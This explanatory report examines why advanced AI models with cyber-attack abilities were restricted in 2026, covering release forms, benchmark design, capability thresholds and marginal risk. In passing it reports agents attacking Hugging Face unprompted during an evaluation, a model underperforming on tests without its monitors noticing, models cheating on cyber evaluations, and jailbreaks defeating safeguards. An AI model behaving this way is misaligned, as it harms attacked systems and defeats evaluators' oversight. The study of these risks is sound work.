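# Cyber-attack capability and unpredictable risk as grounds for restricting the release of advanced AI models

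## The models, the restrictions and the three reasons given for them

Since April 2026, AI developers and the US government have delayed, narrowed or withdrawn access to several of the most capable AI models, mainly because these models can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The models are large neural networks that companies train on text and computer code. A model's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine how it responds to a request. The two companies most involved are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

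The first of these restrictions came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's statement that day, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

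"Release" means making a model usable, by any route, by people outside the company that built it. A restriction is any company or government measure that delays a release or narrows who may use the model. A hold is a restriction that lasts for a set period before wider release.

### Flaws, attacks and safeguards

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million front-door locks of one design, and the latch slips if someone lifts the handle while turning it. The fault is a vulnerability. It is also a zero-day until the manufacturer learns of it, because no repair exists yet (in software, the repair is a patch). Finding the fault is vulnerability discovery. Opening such doors reliably, in a few seconds and in the dark, takes further work, perhaps filing a tool to the right shape. The tool is an exploit, and making it is exploit development.

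Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched the flaw.

According to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities have been exploited, because developing exploits takes experts time and money. According to the analysis, Mythos stands out less for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them, which it can do without human help and perhaps within hours of discovery.

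A publicly available AI model is like an expert locksmith answering a public telephone line, where the callers include homeowners, lock-makers and burglars. AI companies train the model to refuse dangerous requests, much as the locksmith might be told not to help with break-ins. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous, like a supervisor who listens in and cuts off suspicious calls. Monitoring and account checks provide further safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting past the safeguards, as when a burglar gets a break-in method by claiming to be setting an exam for apprentices. Jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of behaviours.

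Someone defending a computer system and someone attacking it may ask a model the same question in the same words, so a classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also block some defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company accepted this trade-off and set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company still thought that no model could be made fully proof against jailbreaks.

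### Forms of release, and which of them a company can undo

Before a company releases a model, only its staff and its own automated systems run it. This internal use can still be dangerous. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, in several cases during security tests.

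The narrowest form of release is trusted access, which admits only vetted users, such as companies that maintain important software. Mythos Preview was released this way. R&D World (2026) gives two examples from OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went to approved security partners, and GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model which the company restricted over fears of biological misuse.

Anyone can sign up for a public service with safeguards, but the model stays on computers that the company controls or rents, and every request passes through the company's filters. A company can release the same model to the public and to a restricted group at the same time. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders with fewer. A release decision therefore covers the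 safeguards and the users as well as the model.

A company can withdraw either kind of hosted access. Anthropic did so on 12 June, when a government order barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both off for every customer. Access resumed on 1 July. Withdrawal stops future use, but it does not undo exploits that people have already built or remove answers that a rival has collected to train its own model (a practice known as distillation). Vetting can also fail. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

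When a company releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that make up the model. Anyone can copy the file, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The company's classifiers and account checks run on its own servers, so they don't cover these copies. No order can retrieve the copies either, which makes this the only form of release that nobody can undo. A given level of danger therefore calls for more caution before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

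### From GPT-2 to the pause of November 2026

One precedent for these restrictions is GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published a replica.

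GPT-2 is weak evidence for or against later restrictions, though sceptics often cite it as a false alarm. The absence of misuse after a cautious release does not show what would have happened after a careless one. The danger in 2019 was also a forecast about how people might use fluent text, whereas in April 2026 Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs. The replica offers a more lasting lesson, which is that withholding a model may help only briefly. Seven years after GPT-2's release, *After Mythos*, from the US policy group ARI, called Mythos possibly the first frontier model in years that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release.

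The main events run as follows.

- February to November 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four stages.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which calls for a voluntary framework for early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities.
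- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group.
- 12 June 2026: The government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, as it explains in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).
- 30 June 2026: The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
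- August 2026: The government completes the framework that the June order called for, but does not publish it.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raise safety concerns.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes.
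- 30 November 2026: Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These restrictions differ in who imposed them. Anthropic acted on its own in April and November, OpenAI complied with a US government request in June, and only the export controls of 12 June were legally binding. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the GPT-5.6 request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. However, informal control had begun earlier. The policy writer Dean Ball reported in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* in May that the White House had refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos to more infrastructure companies.

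The restrictions were also short. Nine weeks passed between the withholding of Mythos Preview and the public release of a model of the same class. The GPT-5.6 preview was to last thirteen days. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported on 8 July that the White House had cleared a general launch for the next day. OpenAI had complied but objected that such a process should not become the norm, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as from everyone else.

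### The argument from attack capability

The reason that companies and officials give most often runs like this.

1. The model can find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working exploits, at a level few people can match.
2. If the company releases it, some users will try to attack with it, and the safeguards will not stop them all.
3. Those attackers could then do substantially more damage than they can with the tools and models they already have.
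4. While a restriction lasts, defenders can use the model to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find.
5. So the company or the government should restrict the release until defenders have had that time.

The argument depends on premise 3. The extra damage it describes is the marginal risk of a release, and a model can be very capable and still add little marginal risk. Anthropic made this point about the jailbreak behind the June suspension, reporting that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Premise 4 describes a head start, a period when defenders can use a capability that attackers cannot. Just Security accepts the reasoning but warns that restriction "only buys time", because rivals will catch up.

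Dean Ball objects that secure software needs many defenders, large and small, to have such models, and that a restriction denies most of them access. Ball also argues that a government with sole control over release would have a motive to leave some software insecure, because governments sometimes keep the flaws they find secret for espionage. Ball accepts that a model like Mythos should not be released to the public on the day its training ends, but these arguments count against long restrictions and against giving defensive access to only a few large firms.

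### The argument from unidentified risk

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. According to ARI, the company's chief science officer said hacking was one of many areas in which the model surpassed its predecessors. If general improvement can produce one dangerous ability as a by-product, it may produce others that nobody has thought to look for. The harms such abilities could cause are unidentified risks, meaning that nobody has listed them or can estimate how likely they are.

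1. General training produces abilities that the developer did not specifically aim for.
2. Tests before release look for harms that somebody has already imagined.
3. A model can therefore pass every test and still be capable of a serious harm that is on no list.
4. A period of restricted use would bring such a harm to light, or limit the damage, before everyone has access.
5. So a restriction can be right even when the tests have found nothing in particular.

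The argument depends mainly on premise 4. The first three premises are true of every new model, including harmless ones, and on their own they would justify withholding all of them forever. A hold could be sensible rather than endless if there is some reason to expect that vetted users will find, in the time allowed, what the testers missed.

Mythos supports this argument less than it seems to, because Anthropic knew about the hacking skill before any release. A better example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked it in July during an evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and that the attack had nothing to do with their task. But a restriction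 on release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened before any public release.

### The argument from uncertain timing

Even the people building the models can forecast dangerous abilities only roughly. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet "in 6–12 months". Predicting when others will gain an ability is no easier. In April Anthropic expected others to match Mythos before long but did not name a month. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up with leading American models within months. New models also come out more often than they did. R&D World cites one tracker's estimate that the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases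 fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in the first part of 2026.

1. Nobody, the laboratories included, can say when a dangerous ability will appear or how soon rivals and open-weight models will match it.
2. Defences take time to build. Organisations often install a patch weeks or months after its publication, and new safeguards and laws can take longer.
3. Releasing too early costs more than releasing too late, because a wave of successful attacks is permanent while a delayed benefit still arrives.
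4. So, when the timing is uncertain, the company or the government should wait.

This argument depends on premise 3, which is not always true. If an equally able open-weight model appears during a hold, attackers get the capability anyway, and defenders outside the trusted group have gone weeks without it. Their losses may be permanent too. Uncertainty about timing can therefore favour giving defenders a model quickly as much as it favours waiting.

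In practice, developers combine the three reasons, but the main one varies by case. Mythos Preview was withheld mainly because of its attack capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not, in its tests, built a complete working attack on its own, which left it below the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI justified the model's phased release partly by citing what its benchmarks could not capture, which is the argument from unidentified risk. Anthropic's pause in November rests on timing, because the company wants its protections to keep up with the pace of development.

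### The questions in order

Anyone deciding on a restriction, or judging one already in force, has to answer seven questions. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the argument from attack capability fails, but the other two arguments are unaffected.

1. Can the model do it? The test is whether it can attack real, defended systems, which is harder than solving exercises.
2. What harm would release add, given the tools and models that attackers already have?
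3. How much should risks that nobody has listed count, and would a restriction help to find them?
4. How long should the hold last, and what event or evidence should end it?
5. Do the safeguards suffice for a wider release, once the decision-maker allows for the jailbreaks that people will find?
6. Would a restriction reach the danger, or does the danger lie in internal use, theft, a rival's model or weights that are already public?
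7. Does whoever imposes the restriction have lawful authority, and does the affected company get reasons and a chance to answer them? In May, Dean Ball could find no particular legal authority behind the White House's control over access to Mythos.

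## Testing whether a model can attack real systems

Several kinds of test help assess whether a model can break into systems that people use and defend. They measure different skills, and a model can score very highly on one and fail another.

### Finding a flaw and using it

A common flaw is the buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there. Someone who finds one may only be able to crash the program. To take control, an attacker has to work out exactly which data will overwrite the right bytes and make the program run the attacker's instructions. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, uses a similar example to distinguish vulnerability discovery from exploit development.

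An attack requires both discovering a flaw and developing an exploit, the code that makes use of it. An attacker who can't discover flaws depends on those that other people have published, and can reach only machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Exploit development has become harder over the years because browsers now run each web page's code inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that contains the damage. Escaping it usually takes several flaws used in sequence. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from a US policy institute, Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox and gain higher privileges on the computer. Anthropic said the same work would have taken experts weeks.

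Exploit development also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves to maintainers that a suspected flaw is real. An exploit is only part of an attack. The attacker must also find a vulnerable machine, deliver the exploit, and then move from machine to machine towards the goal.

### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a small, vulnerable system. The model must break in and return the string, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty. Digital Today reported in the spring that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on the hardest level and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 took under eleven minutes to finish one task that AISI thought could take a specialist about twelve hours.

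These tasks are more clearly defined than real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the large American developers, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the model is told there is a flag and instructed to get it. Published solutions may also have been in its training data.

A score also depends on how many tries the scoring method allows. AISI reports the success rate on a single try. OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve tries, and allows sixteen on its simulated networks. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore scores 10 per cent on a single try and about 81 per cent with sixteen. The higher figure is more relevant when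 an attacker can fail unnoticed, and the lower one when the first failure would alert the defenders.

Exploit benchmarks begin a step later, giving the model a flaw that somebody has already found and patched and asking it to turn that flaw into an attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, the model gets the vulnerable version of V8, the patch and up to 300 turns. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, ranging from triggering the bug to arbitrary code execution. For the more advanced capabilities, it repeats the exploit with memory laid out differently each time, so that a model cannot pass by writing in an address it happened to see. A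 model's score is the average share of the 16 capabilities it achieves, so it can score 50 per cent without completing a single exploit.

Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model that Cheng and colleagues ran reached that level on any of them. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials itself, but the benchmark's developers checked the transcripts. Mythos Preview carried out an exploit plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of those developers, had once discussed with another expert and dropped as too complex.

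ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and a range of open-source programs. The model has two hours to run code that the target should forbid and retrieve a flag. In the standard set-up, the testers switch off some of the target's defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 per cent) and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws permit such an attack. If 65 per cent do, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27 per cent of the tasks that can be solved.

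Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find a flaw, because the model is given the flaw at the start. The highest level of ExploitBench corresponds roughly to controlling one browser tab, not the whole computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, but OpenAI had not seen it build a complete working attack on a browser by itself.

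### How big a step Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI merged about fifteen benchmarks into a single cyber index and drew a straight line through the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. On the earlier trend, a model this capable would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a test on smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploit construction and only one is explicitly about defence, so the 7-month lead mainly reflects exploit development.

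Epoch AI had no comparable test of how well models discover flaws, because the existing tests had become too easy for them. It counted publicly recorded flaws instead. At 21 organisations, the number rated High or Critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. Records lag behind discoveries, so the true rise was probably larger.

The number of flaws found is the money spent searching multiplied by the flaws found per dollar, so a 3.6-fold rise in spending would raise the count 3.6-fold even if the models were no better than before. Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in model credits to its partners, and OpenAI was funding its own defensive programme, Daybreak. To separate the effect of spending from that of better models, someone would have to give an older model the same budget on the same code. Epoch AI also cites the security startup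 AISLE, which says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a large program for an unknown one, but the result still weakens the idea that discovery began with Mythos.

Users also disagreed about how good Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new class of flaw. For the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices, the model reported one real, low-severity flaw and four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than the AI tools the project had used earlier.

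The two accounts are compatible because Mozilla was comparing the model with people, while curl's maintainer was comparing it with earlier AI. Epoch AI infers from the curl result that older models could already find most of what Mythos Preview finds. That may be right, but the inference rests heavily on one of the most audited programs in the world. If curl had only one flaw left, even a far better tool would have found only one. Overall, Epoch AI sees a clear jump in exploit development but is uncertain about a jump in discovery, where the gain may be mostly fewer false alarms and better ranking of what to fix first. IAPS had concluded from Anthropic's April material that discovery was the largest advance. The later benchmarks favour Epoch AI's reading, and Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to build complete attacks.

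### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI had two in the spring of 2026. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial site. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in the first round the model finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed "Cooling Tower". According to The Decoder, it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial controls. AISI then received a later version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts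 and became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so for a decision-maker the change from no completions to some is more informative than the exact fraction.

Both networks were small and weakly defended, and each contained a route that the designers had planted. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy has separate corporate, management and research zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that detects attacks. The designers did not plant a route into it. The model was told to recover the scrambled password of the research zone's chief administrator and was given no further guidance.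 AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would complete the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its underlying success rate on this network at roughly 74 per cent or higher. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier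 ranges.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though the models had no passwords, so the test shows little about whether they could break in from outside. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. Most importantly, no human or AI defenders were watching for the attack or responding to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

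The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, a test that asks models to find and use unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on Easy challenges, 30 per cent on Medium and 39 per cent on Hard, up from 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model.

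It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved much on its predecessor. OpenAI rates both at the highest level of its cyber scale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi reviews the newer model's system card, OpenAI's description of its safety tests, and finds that AISI places the model at the frontier while Irregular's results show no gain. On Zero Energy, the two models differed mainly in speed and cost.

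The evidence is more indirect for Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The system card for the preceding versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes those versions as the strongest at cyber tasks of any model Anthropic had released, equal to or better than Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scores about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's general index. That index covers every kind of task, so it gives reason to expect similar cyber ability but doesn't measure it.

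As of December 2026, the best models can take over a small, well-configured network that nobody is watching. We don't yet know how they would fare against an alert security team. This matters a good deal for any restriction meant to protect banks or power companies, which employ such teams. For the many organisations without one, the tests are already realistic enough to show that these models can attack real systems.

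### Why scores come out too low or too high

A common reason for a low score is that the model ran out of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. Testers cap the number to save money or keep results comparable. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks and up to 100 million on "The Last Ones", where performance was still rising at the cap. IAPS notes that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by as much as 59 per cent. An attacker with money would not stop at the cap. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so a 2.5-million limit would have ended it long before it finished.

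Testers may also have the wrong version of a model. Many people concluded in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. That was nearly true of the early version AISI first tested, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several tests also hid the difference because both models already scored near the maximum. The same problem now affects "The Last Ones", which GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were almost completing by the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

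A newer difficulty is that a model might deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when instructed to, could do this without its monitors noticing. This is one of several reasons why a failed test cannot prove that a model lacks an ability.

Test scores are often inflated because the model has already seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, whose flaws had been public for some time. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. The model scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. During the same test, the model found and used two zero-days, which is more worrying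 than a high score.

Models also take shortcuts. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 of them without using the flaw it had been told to use, and the main score excludes those. That is correct for measuring a particular skill, but an attacker does not care which flaw gives access, so the full 226 is arguably the relevant number for a release decision.

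Almost all of these tests lack defenders, which raises scores. On AISI's earlier ranges, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms and could keep trying a method that was easy to detect, whereas on a real network the first alarm might have ended the attack.

### Setting a threshold

Developers turn such results into decisions using capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards or restrictions apply. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual method. A company starts from severe outcomes, such as the destruction of a power grid's control systems, traces the steps an attacker would take to cause them, and identifies the steps where a lack of skill or labour stops most attackers today. The threshold describes a model that would remove such a bottleneck, and the company then chooses tests for that ability. Some thresholds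 use other criteria, such as the computing power used in training, which is easy to calculate but a poor measure of danger.

The Forum's members had settled on the following cyber thresholds by January 2026. Where a company has several levels, the table gives one.

| Company | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
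| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Compromise a company-sized network with best-practice protection, from start to finish, automatically |
| Microsoft (Critical) | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or an expert carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
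| OpenAI (Critical) | Build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

The same evidence can meet one of these thresholds and leave it unclear whether another has been met. Zero Energy fits the second half of OpenAI's definition well, because the model was given only a goal and had to find its own route. A company could argue that the network was too small and its patches too old to meet Meta's wording. The Forum concedes that "significant" help has no agreed meaning, that nobody has defined best-practice security, and that no particular combination of tests settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most frameworks also focus on novices and pay little attention to what state hackers might gain.

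When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, the company restricted the model's release but did not stop it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September experts had watched the model build a complete browser attack that ran commands on the computer itself, and take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical and began releasing it two days later, with stronger safeguards and its most advanced cyber functions reserved for approved users. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. thezvi points out that because Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, the threshold can no longer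 distinguish Astra from a more dangerous successor.

The US government has its own threshold, which is classified. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency decides which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". The secrecy is partly justified, because public tasks end up in training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, and a list of the attacks that worry the agency would be useful to an adversary. A government test could also address IAPS's complaint that most evaluations, including those of Mythos, rely mainly on developers' reports about their own models.

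Outsiders cannot tell whether a classified test is saturated, whether it allows one attempt or sixteen, how many tokens the model may use, or whether anyone defends the target. Any of these could determine whether a model is covered. A company cannot work out in advance whether its next model will be covered unless officials tell it, and nobody outside government can check that two companies with similar models get the same treatment. Much of this problem is avoidable because the standard can be public while the tasks stay secret. OpenAI does roughly this by publishing its definition of Critical and keeping its newest exploit test private. The agency could likewise publish the kind of target, the token budget, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and classify only the flaws used in the test.

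## Estimating the harm that release would add

A model that scores high on these tests could help an attacker. The extra damage attackers would do with it also depends on what they can already do without it and on how much its release would help defenders.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. To estimate it, a decision-maker has to compare two futures that differ only in whether the company releases the model.

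Suppose attackers use a newly released model to carry out 100 intrusions a month. They would have managed 60 of these with the weaker models already on the market, so the release adds 40. Defenders also use the new model to find and repair flaws. If their repairs prevent 70 intrusions a month, the release lowers the total by 30. If organisations install the repairs so slowly that they prevent only 20, the release raises the total by 20. The model is equally capable in both cases, so the decision whether to restrict it cannot rest on capability alone.

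The change in harm from release is (A − B) − D, where A is the number of intrusions that attackers carry out with the model, B is the number of those they would have carried out without it, and D is the number that defenders prevent because they have the model. In the example, release does net harm if D is below 40.

Nobody can observe B directly, because it is what would have happened without the release. It also rises over time. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, argues that such abilities had followed a visible trend for nearly two years. If so, the gap between A and B for any one model shrinks each month, whether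 or not its maker releases it. D needs the same correction as A, since defenders could have prevented some intrusions with older models.

A also varies with the attacker. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that moderately skilled groups gain most from AI, because state hackers could already do most of what the models offer and novices often fail to notice when a model's code is wrong. The limit on novices may not last, because they would have fewer errors to catch if a model could run a whole attack and correct its own mistakes.

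Counting intrusions gives each one equal weight. Forty break-ins at small websites may do less harm than one at a water company, so an estimate of harm has to weight each intrusion by its likely damage.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model ground invasions and attacks on software. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

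A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently, each with the same probability *p* of finding each flaw. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, which on average number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers have 9 to use. At 50 per cent they have 25, and at 90 per cent they have 9 again. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra searching by both mostly gives attackers more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half, defenders also find most of the flaws that attackers find, and extra searching by both leaves attackers with fewer to use.

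AI makes it practical to search programs that nobody had examined closely before, which raises *p*. Attackers and defenders may also find more of the same flaws than the calculation assumes, especially if they use similar models. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the team behind OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, has seen several cases where a researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. Overlap helps defenders because they can fix the flaws that both sides find.

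In the long run, AI that finds software flaws should help defenders more than attackers, especially when developers scan code before they ship it. For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

But the calculation assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In practice, it remains useful until a maintainer writes a patch and every user installs it. Attackers can compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program to find the flaw, so people who haven't installed the patch are in more danger than they were before its release. Some industrial and household devices never receive updates.

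Exploit development makes this worse. Attackers have so far ignored nearly all known flaws. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. Many of the rest are not worth exploiting however little it costs, but cheaper exploits make attacks on the others more likely. Small targets are also more exposed. Meserole warns that poorly defended water, energy, healthcare and local government bodies may become worth attacking as automation lowers the cost.

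Attackers will probably have the advantage in 2026 and 2027 because exploits are easy to develop and patching is slow, even if easier discovery of vulnerabilities later favours defenders. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also expects organisations to be severely vulnerable until their AI-enabled defences are fully in place. How long attackers keep the advantage depends more on how fast people patch than on the models, so the dates are a guess.

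### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest public test of whether a head start leads to repairs. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) lists twelve companies in the founding agreement, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, would join the first fifty or so. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

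By 22 May the partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read the code of these programs, and volunteers often maintain them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, which includes findings by its other Claude models. The count on 2 November was as follows.

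| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
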